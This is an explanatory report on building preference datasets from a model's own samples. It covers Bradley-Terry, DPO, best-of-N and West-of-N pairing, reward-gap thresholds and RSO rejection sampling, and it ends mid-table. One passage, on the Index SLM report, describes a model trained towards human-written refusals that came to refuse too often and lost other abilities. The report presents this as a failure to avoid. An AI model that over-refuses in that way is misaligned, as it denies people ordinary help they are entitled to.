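# Building preference datasets from a model's own outputs with rejection sampling and minimum Bayes risk selection

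## What is a preference dataset, and how can a model's own answers supply one?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. Developers use these datasets late in training to move a language model towards the kind of answer people like. At first people supplied the labels, and sometimes the answers too, which is slow and expensive. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets now hold answers that models wrote and another model judged. Many builders take both answers from the model they are about to train. They sample many answers to each prompt, score them, and use a rule to pick which ones go into the dataset. Different rules applied to the same answers produce different datasets, and so different models.

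### Policies, pairs and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; a program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

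$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Researchers call a model in this role a policy, a reinforcement learning term that fits because it refers to a whole distribution over answers. Two draws for the same prompt usually give different answers, and a model needs this variation to supply both answers in a comparison. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the draws vary.

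A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Developers then train it on example answers to prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the result is the SFT model. In the rest of this report, the SFT model is usually both the starting point for preference training and the model that generates the candidates. A candidate is one sampled answer, before any selection.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. In a simple example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected answer refers only vaguely to light and the atmosphere. "Chosen" is a relative label. Lambert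 points out in the textbook that both answers may be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the difference.

The scores come from a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number as a proxy for human preference. Builders often start with the SFT model, add a layer that outputs this number, and train the whole model on comparisons labelled by people.

Five candidates for one prompt will serve as an example throughout:

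| Candidate | Content | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | An acceptable answer | 1.0 |
| B | A paraphrase of A | 0.9 |
| C | Another paraphrase of A | 0.8 |
| D | A different answer | 1.6 |
| E | A poor answer | −0.6 |

Nothing in the table settles whether D really is the best answer or only one that the reward model overrates.

### From comparisons to a training loss

To train on comparisons, one needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

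$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the rewards of the two answers. The probability that a judge prefers the first answer is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both rewards. This equals the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the first reward minus the second, which turns any difference into a probability and a difference of zero into one half. For D against E the difference is 2.2, so the model predicts that judges prefer D 90% of the time. For A against C the difference is 0.2, which gives 55%. Adding ten to all five rewards would leave every prediction unchanged, because only the differences matter. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. Training a reward model means adjusting it until the formula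 gives high probability to the choices people made, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the labelled pairs.

The next question is what policy to aim for. Simply maximising reward would be reckless, because a reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those it was trained on. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, ordinarily the SFT model:

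$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The goal is to find the policy that maximizes the average reward of its answers minus $\beta$ times its distance from the reference. The distance is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the new policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

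This objective has an exact solution, the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The solution $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over all possible answers. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

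Suppose the five candidates were the only possible answers and the SFT model gave each a probability of 20%. The optimal policy gives D 38% and E 4% with $\beta=1$, and 57% and under 1% with $\beta=0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, D gets more than 99%. A small $\beta$ therefore puts nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, while a very large one leaves the SFT model's probabilities almost unchanged. At $\beta=1$ the three paraphrases together still have 57%, more than D, because there are three of them.

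For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy $\pi$ gives the answer more probability than the reference model does. Solved for the reward, the formula for the optimal policy then reads

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\log Z(x)\big).$$

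Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for high probability on the observed choices, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\{h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\}\big)\Big].$$

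In words: measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference model, do the same for the rejected answer, and subtract. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Take the pair (D, E) with $\beta=0.1$. Before training the policy and the reference are identical, both ratios are one, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of D and halves that of E, the loss drops to about 0.626. Each update pushes D up and E down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. (Rafailov and colleagues use one $\beta$ in both the objective and the loss. Later work separates them, into a sampling beta that shapes the target distribution and a loss beta inside the DPO formula.)

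Two features of this loss matter when building a dataset. First, it does not include the rewards, so it treats a pair with a reward gap of 2.2 the same as a pair with a gap of 0.2. Only the selection rule can take the size of the gap into account. Second, the loss constrains only the difference between two log ratios. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, and the lost probability may go to answers that appear in no pair. Researchers do not yet know how much harm this does.

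### Four steps from prompt to pair

In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the builder samples two answers per prompt from the reference model and a person picks the better one. The automated version has four steps:

1. Sample $N$ candidates for each prompt.
2. Score the candidates.
3. Select the candidates to keep.
4. Pair them, one chosen and one rejected.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the conventional setup, in which a reward model scores a handful of candidates per prompt, often five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates form the pair. This is called best-worst pairing, or West-of-N, a name Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) coined in *West-of-N* from "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". In the running example, it gives the pair (D, E). Candidates A, B and C are discarded, so the pair doesn't record that three of the five samples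 agreed.

Each step involves choices. When sampling, the builder chooses how many candidates to draw, at what temperature, and from which model. Pace and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt, and *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), on models that handle images, used 32. Temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 are common. The candidates can also come from more than one model. For the preference data in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA's team sampled from several intermediate versions of its model to get variety, and also sampled repeatedly from the best version alone, which gave harder comparisons.

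The answers can be scored by a reward model, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, or an automatic check if the task has a verifiable answer. The Nemotron team first ranked answers with a judge model and later explored using its own reward model. Good scoring seems to matter. In the experiments on visual models, training on the model's own samples was not enough by itself, and the gains depended on scoring each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

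The methods differ most in selection, but builders also pair the selected answers in quite different ways. *OffSeeker* (2026), which is about agents that carry out long research tasks, pairs each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst. Applied to the five candidates, that rule would give four pairs, (D, C), (D, E), (A, C) and (A, E), where best-worst pairing gives one. But A and C are paraphrases of each other whose rewards differ by only 0.2 points, and DPO would treat the preference for A over C as equally strong as the one for D over E.

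Other builders discard such pairs. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reword the way people explain events in their lives, requires a gap of at least 0.5 between the two scores and filters out near-duplicates by word overlap. If the scales were comparable, (A, C) would fail the gap requirement. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops pairs with equal scores and pairs whose answers differ by more than 100 words. The length limit makes sense because judges tend to favour long answers, so a model trained on pairs with very unequal lengths could learn to ramble. Pace and colleagues keep a pair only if the scorer ranks the two answers with high confidence and both are reasonably likely under the policy.

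### Why take the answers from the model itself?

The simplest reason is money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Sampling another candidate takes some computing time but doesn't require hiring anyone.

The argument for using the model's own answers instead of, say, well-written human ones rests on the loss rather than on cost. DPO changes the probabilities of the particular answers in the dataset. If the model would hardly ever produce either answer in a pair, training mostly changes the probabilities of text unlike anything users will see. Practitioners call data on-policy when the candidates come from the model in training or from a recent version of it.

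*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of building preference pairs to train a model to refuse unsafe requests. In one, the chosen answer was a human-written refusal and the rejected answer was the SFT model's own response. In the other, the developers used a system prompt to get the SFT model to write the refusal itself. The human-written refusals were very improbable under the SFT model, and training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The self-generated refusals had neither effect. Refusals are unusually formulaic, so the result may not fully apply to essays or code.

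*CroCo* (2026) supports the same conclusion with more ordinary tasks in several languages. It trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs built from the model's own samples, which improved results in 10 of 14 settings. When the same procedure used samples from a different model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and results often stayed flat or got slightly worse. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the samples and not to their quality, but the comparison doesn't fully support this because aya-3B is also the smaller model.

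Lambert describes a rival hypothesis, delta learning, which holds that the contrast between the two answers matters more than where they came from. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently took their chosen answers from one large outside model and their rejected answers from a tiny one, so their pairs were very far from on-policy.

Machine-made pairs can be as good as human ones, at least for some purposes. Pace and colleagues trained a reward model on half of a human preference dataset and used it to pick best-worst pairs for the prompts in the other half. Adding those pairs raised the reward model's accuracy by up to about 2.3%, compared with a typical gain of about 1% from doubling the human data. The method still depends on human judgement, since the model that picked the pairs had learned from people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy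 but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but bias doesn't, and selecting answers with extreme scores may well concentrate it.

### Filtering and pairing

Once a builder has scored candidates, there are two ways to train on them. In filtering, the builder keeps only the good answers, say D, and fine-tunes the model on them with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning, which raises their probability. In pairing, the builder also keeps a bad answer, such as E, and trains the model on the contrast between the two. The choice of rejected answer therefore also affects what the model learns.

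In much of the literature, "rejection sampling" means best-of-N selection, that is, sampling $N$ candidates, keeping the highest-scoring one and fine-tuning on it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use the term in its older statistical sense, for a procedure that accepts or rejects each sample at random so that the accepted ones follow a chosen distribution. The "rejected" answer in a preference pair, unlike a sample rejected by either method, has to stay in the dataset because the pair needs both answers.

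Methods for choosing among candidates use one of three rules. Selection by score keeps the highest-scoring candidate and, if a pair is needed, pairs it with the lowest-scoring one. Statistical rejection sampling, the basis of Liu and colleagues' method RSO, accepts each candidate with a probability that rises with its reward, so that the accepted candidates approximate draws from the optimal policy. Minimum Bayes risk compares the candidates with one another and selects the one that agrees best with the rest. In the example, it would select one of the three paraphrases over D.

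## What does keeping only the highest-scoring answers do?

The simplest selection rule is to keep the highest-scoring answers. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes three projects that trained language models this way in 2023. Meta's Llama 2 team sampled several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the best one, and repeated this for several rounds before starting reinforcement learning. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and ReST (reinforced self-training) used a reward model to select high-reward samples, fine-tuned on those, and repeated the cycle. All three projects trained the model only on high-scoring answers, with the ordinary supervised loss.

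The Llama 2 team called its filter rejection sampling, but the filter is best-of-N selection, which differs from the statistical procedure of that name. Best-of-N keeps exactly one candidate from each batch, and the choice depends on which others are present, so A is kept if D happens not to be in the batch. Once the samples exist, chance plays no part. The statistical procedure accepts each candidate with some probability, so it may keep several or none. Khaki and colleagues use the term in a third way, for discarding pairs of answers whose rewards are too close together.

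### How far best-of-N moves the distribution

Best-of-N selection defines a new policy, whose answers are the highest-scoring of $N$ samples from the SFT model. To compare the two, we give each answer a rank $u$, the probability that a fresh sample from the SFT model scores no higher. We assume for now that ties never happen, so the ranks of fresh samples are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ samples has a rank below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner's rank, $N u^{N-1}$.

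A fresh sample scores below an answer of rank $u$ with probability $u$. Averaging over the winner's rank gives the probability that the winner beats a fresh sample:

$$\int_0^1 u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

A quicker way to get the same result is to draw $N+1$ samples and set one aside at random. Each sample is equally likely to be the highest, so the highest is among the remaining $N$ with probability $N/(N+1)$.

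The KL divergence of best-of-N from the SFT model is the average logarithm of the density ratio. The ranks of fresh samples have density 1, so the ratio is just $N u^{N-1}$:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The first term comes from the constant $N$. The second comes from $(N-1)\log u$, because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ over the winner's rank.

| $N$ | Chance of beating a fresh sample | KL divergence (nats) |
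|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.81 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 200 | 99.5% | 4.30 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At 3.17 nats, a typical best-of-64 answer is about 24 times as likely under best-of-64 as under the SFT model. "Beating" here means scoring higher with the reward model used for selection, and people may disagree with its scores.

Researchers long used $\log N-(N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and that the win rate is at most $N/(N+1)$ if a tie counts as half a win. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gave a second proof of the KL bound and extended it to a family of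 distance measures.

The bound isn't exact because a language model can produce the same answer twice. An answer with a probability of 20% takes up a stretch of ranks 0.2 long. Selection favours the top of that stretch, but the text is the same wherever in the stretch the draw fell, so this part of the shift never appears in the output. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability of each answer:

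$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a new sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Suppose again that the five candidates are the only possible answers, each with a probability of 20%. Then best-of-5 returns D with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. The KL divergence is 0.77 nats, just under the bound of 0.81. With $N=64$, best-of-$N$ almost always returns D, and the divergence is almost at its maximum of $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, about half the bound of 3.17.

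The bound is tight when repeats are unlikely. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is negligible for most long answers because even the most likely wording of a full paragraph is very improbable. The bound is loose when $N$ times the probability of the top-scoring answer is well above one. Beirami and colleagues tested this with Gemma 9B, an open model from Google. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as one asking for the capital of France, the formula already overestimated the KL divergence at around 20 samples. An overestimate makes best-of-N look worse than it is, so published comparisons that relied on the formula were, if anything, biased against it.

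### Best-of-N and the optimal policy at equal KL

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the size of the rewards matters. In best-of-N only their order matters. A fair comparison sets $\beta$ so that both policies are equally far from the SFT model, which for the five candidates means a $\beta$ of about 0.317:

| | SFT model | Best-of-5 | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
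| D (reward 1.6) | 20% | 67.2% | 74.5% |
| A (1.0) | 20% | 25.0% | 11.2% |
| B (0.9) | 20% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| C (0.8) | 20% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| E (−0.6) | 20% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average reward | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 50% | 81.7% | 80.8% |

A and C are paraphrases with nearly equal rewards, but A is 25 times as likely as C under best-of-5 and less than twice as likely under the optimal policy. The optimal policy has the higher average reward, because no policy with the same KL divergence can do better, but best-of-5 has a slightly higher win rate.

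This result holds beyond the example. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-N is essentially the optimal policy for a transformed reward, one that keeps the answers in the same order but changes the distances between them. The derivation above suggests that this reward is $N-1$ times the logarithm of the rank. With $\beta=1$, $\exp(r/\beta)$ then becomes $u^{N-1}$, the best-of-N density up to a constant. The paper also shows that this transformation gives the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Among methods that can only sample and score answers, best-of-N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, but more sophisticated algorithms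 do better on average reward.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that with the original rewards, the two policies are identical only if the rewards have a maximum $b$ and the probability of a reward no higher than $\ell$ is $\exp\big((\ell-b)/(\beta(N-1))\big)$ for every $\ell$ up to $b$. Nothing in the training of a reward model makes its rewards follow this distribution.

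For long answers, the two policies converge under weaker conditions. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) assume that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Under these assumptions, if $N$ is the exponential of the allowed KL divergence, the average rewards of the two policies become equal as answers get longer, and the policies themselves become close. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of earlier text. Both results require $N$ to grow exponentially with answer length, so they offer little direct evidence about 64 samples of a page-long text.

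In an example with only three possible answers, though, Beirami and colleagues found that the two policies could give each answer quite different probabilities and still have nearly the same win rate at every KL divergence. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-N, under strong assumptions, as an optimal policy whose $\beta$ shrinks slowly as $N$ grows.

Another filter, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, samples until an answer reaches a fixed reward. If a fresh sample passes with probability $w$, the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and the win rate is $1-w/2$. With a threshold of 1.0, only A and D pass, so $w$ is 0.4, the divergence is 0.92 nats and the win rate is 80%. Best-of-5 does better on both measures but always takes five samples, while the threshold takes 2.5 on average. Beirami and colleagues find that, in general, best-of-N gains more for a given KL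 divergence, but the threshold raises reward more for a given amount of computing.

All these figures describe the answers in the dataset, not the trained model. Fine-tuning on the winners pulls the model towards the best-of-N policy, and a model that learned this policy perfectly would produce in one draw what selection finds in $N$. *BOND* trains the model to match the policy directly, by minimising a mixture of the KL divergences in both directions between the two. Preference training does not inherently stop at the best-of-N policy, so when a model is trained with DPO on best-of-N winners, its distance from the SFT model can end up below or above the bound, depending on the loss beta and the length of training.

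### Best-worst pairs and West-of-N

Best-worst pairing also keeps the lowest-scoring candidate, whose average rank is $1/(N+1)$ by the same argument. With $N=5$, the chosen answer is on average at the 83rd percentile of the SFT model's output and the rejected one at the 17th. With $N=64$, they are on average at about the 98th and the 2nd.

Pace and colleagues used such pairs to train reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, dialogues that tested helpfulness and harmlessness, and general chat. To choose the pairs, they used a scorer that compared two answers at a time, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each answer alone. Comparing all 64 candidates with one another would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt, so they ran a knock-out tournament, which takes 94. It started with 32 random pairings, then winners met winners and losers met losers until one overall winner and one overall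 loser remained.

The argument for pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is that the scorer is less likely to rank them the wrong way round. Pace and colleagues prove that if the scorer's preference probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough candidates the best-worst label is right with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$. An error of at most 0.05 would thus guarantee 90% correct labels. The proof relies on two unsafe assumptions: that the error limit holds for every possible pair, including the strangest answers the model can produce, and that some pair exists on which judges would never disagree.

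The experiments are more persuasive. On the Reddit summaries, Pace and colleagues compared three ways of adding machine-labelled pairs to half of the human data. They measured how often each resulting reward model agreed with held-out human choices. They also had the reward model pick the best of 64 summaries, and a separately trained judge compared its pick with an ordinary sample:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Win rate of the best-of-64 pick |
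|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| … plus two random answers, labelled by the scorer | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| … plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| … plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling two random answers slightly worsened results, because the answers were often similar in quality and the scorer's mistakes carried over into the labels. Only pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one improved both measures. The gains grew with $N$ up to 64, the largest value tested, and were smaller on datasets where the original scorer was less accurate.

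### Pairs above a reward gap

Best-worst pairing yields one pair per prompt even when all the candidates are about equally good. RS-DPO, the method of Khaki and colleagues, sets a minimum gap instead. It considers every possible pair of candidates and keeps those that satisfy

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)}{\tau}\right)>\eta.$$

With $\tau=1$, the left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers the first answer. A threshold $\eta$ of 0.85 admits only pairs for which the reward model puts this probability at 85% or higher, which requires a reward difference of at least about 1.73. Raising $\tau$ makes the test stricter. Among the five candidates, only (D, E) passes at 0.90 or 0.85. At 0.80 the rule also admits (A, E), (B, E) and (C, E). E is the rejected answer in all four pairs, and D is still not paired with A, although D scored higher.

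The experiments used Llama-2-7B, with 16 answers per prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. These results are for about 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figure is the win rate against an older OpenAI model, also judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Pairs or answers | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
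| SFT model only | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| DPO, original annotated pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| DPO, best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| DPO, best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

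The clearest result is that filtering alone is weak. Fine-tuning on only the best of 16 answers did not change the AlpacaEval score and lowered the MT-Bench score, while training on the same answers paired with the worst ones raised both. On a second set of prompts, from the question-answering dataset WebGPT, filtering helped, but less than the better pairing rules did.

The advantage of the threshold over best-worst pairing is less certain. Khaki and colleagues describe their method as consistently superior, but their results don't fully support this. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so the first two thresholds are indistinguishable from best-worst pairing on that test. With a weaker reward model on the WebGPT prompts, a threshold of 0.90 did slightly worse than best-worst pairing on both tests. With a stronger one, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80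 doubled the number of pairs and cut the AlpacaEval score from 74.9% to 67.6%. When Khaki and colleagues reduced the helpfulness pairs to 10,300 to match the other methods, RS-DPO scored 5.37 on MT-Bench against 5.34, so most of its benefit probably comes from having more pairs.

A threshold also changes which prompts the model trains on. In the WebGPT run with the weaker reward model, the strictest setting produced 3,449 pairs from 12,193 prompts, so at least 72% of the prompts contributed no pairs.

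### A recipe from 2026

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, published the full recipe for a pair of open Japanese-English models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. It combines best-worst pairing with thresholds. The developers took most of their prompts at random from the supervised fine-tuning data and added a set of safety prompts. For each prompt they drew four answers from the SFT model at a temperature of 1.0, and separately for each of the two models, so that each trained on its own output. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which graded helpfulness from 1 to 10 or, for the safety prompts, safety from 1 to 5. Each best-worst pair then had to pass three filters:

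| Filter | Helpfulness prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | above 6 | above 3 |
| Gap between top and bottom score | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Ratio of the two lengths | at most 1.5 | at most 1.5 |

The developers give a reason only for the length cap, but the purpose of the other two rules is easy to guess. Without a floor on the top score, a pair graded 4 and 2 would train the model towards an answer that the judge graded poorly. The minimum gap guards against noise in the grades. A judge that gives one answer a 7 and another an 8 might well reverse them on a second reading, and DPO would give that pair as much weight as one graded 9 and 3. The length cap keeps the model from learning that longer answers are better. It is a ratio because fifty extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

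Ties are common with whole-number grades. When several answers share the lowest score, the recipe picks up to two of them at random and pairs each with the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the judge gives sample D a 9 and the three paraphrases, A, B and C, a 7 each. The gap is 2, so the recipe pairs D with two of the paraphrases and labels both as rejected, even though they are acceptable answers.

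The recipe produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Training used two passes of DPO over the data, with a beta of 0.5, five times the value in RS-DPO. The benchmark scores are for the finished models, so we can't tell from them how much the pairs contributed.

The filters keep mostly problems that the model solves on some attempts and not on others. The models can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering, and on a set of Japanese school mathematics problems the smaller model yielded 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The count most likely falls because with more reasoning all four answers tend to be right, so there is no two-point gap between their scores. The filters also drop problems on which all four answers fail, because the top score is too low.

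## How does statistical rejection sampling decide which candidates to keep?

Statistical rejection sampling is useful when a program can't sample directly from a target distribution. The program draws from an easier distribution instead and discards some of the draws at random. In RSO, Liu and colleagues use the SFT model as the easier distribution and the optimal policy as the target.

### From human comparisons to four pairs

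RSO needs an SFT model and a set of human comparisons. It then makes its pairs in five steps:

1. Train a ranking model on the human comparisons.
2. Sample 64 candidates for each prompt from the SFT model.
3. Use the ranking model to give each candidate a reward.
4. Accept eight candidates by rejection sampling.
5. Group the eight into four pairs and let the ranking model label the better answer in each.

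The ranking model takes a prompt and two answers and outputs one of two letters, each standing for one answer. The probability of the first letter, $\rho(x,y_1,y_2)$, estimates the probability that people prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues built theirs from T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and randomly swapped the two answers so that it would not learn to favour a position. On human comparisons held back from training, its choice matched the human one 73% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts and 70% for dialogue replies.

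Rejection sampling needs one number per candidate, while this model only compares two answers. Liu and colleagues therefore compare every candidate with the same baseline answer $y_b$, a random sample from the SFT model, and set the baseline's reward to zero. Under Bradley-Terry, a candidate with reward $r$ then beats the baseline with probability $\sigma(r)$. Inverting $\sigma$ recovers the reward:

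$$r(x,y)=\operatorname{logit}\rho(x,y,y_b)=\log\frac{\rho(x,y,y_b)}{1-\rho(x,y,y_b)}.$$

The fraction is the odds that the candidate beats the baseline. If the rewards in the running example came from such a model, D's reward of 1.6 would mean an 83% chance of winning, or odds of about 5 to 1, and E's −0.6 would mean a 35% chance.

If the ranking model followed Bradley-Terry exactly, the choice of baseline wouldn't matter, because changing it would add the same constant to every reward. In practice no ranking model does, and the logit magnifies small errors when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Against a very poor baseline, two good candidates might win with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. Their rewards would then differ by 0.7, and at RSO's usual settings the second would be four times as likely to be kept as the first. One could instead compare many pairs of candidates and solve for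 all the rewards together, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

Using a single baseline keeps computation low. Scoring the 64 candidates takes 63 comparisons, labelling the pairs takes four more, and the ranking model generates only one token per comparison. Sampling and ranking together took less than 10% of the total training time.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose a program can sample from the SFT model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but wants draws from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Choose a constant $M$ large enough that $M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is at least $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ for every answer. Draw an answer $y$ from the SFT model and a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and accept $y$ if

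$$u<\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The probability of drawing a particular answer and then accepting it is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M}.$$

The probability of drawing a particular answer $y$ and accepting it is $\pi^*(y\mid x)/M$. Summing this over all answers gives $1/M$, the overall chance that a draw is accepted. Dividing the first probability by the second gives $\pi^*(y\mid x)$, so an accepted answer is an exact draw from the optimal policy, even though every candidate came from the SFT model.

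The rule seems to require $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and the smallest $M$ that works is the largest value this ratio can take, $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any answer. Dividing one by the other cancels $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

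The SFT model's probabilities have disappeared too. The program needs only the gap between a candidate's reward and the highest reward, measured in units of $\beta$. An answer with the highest reward always survives. One that falls short by $\beta$ survives 37% of the time, and one that falls short by $2\beta$ survives 14% of the time. The expected acceptance rate is the average of these probabilities over the SFT model's answers:

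$$\frac{1}{M}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

For the five candidates, the acceptance probabilities are:

| Candidate | Reward | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.5$, after D is gone | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.6 | 1 | – | 1 |
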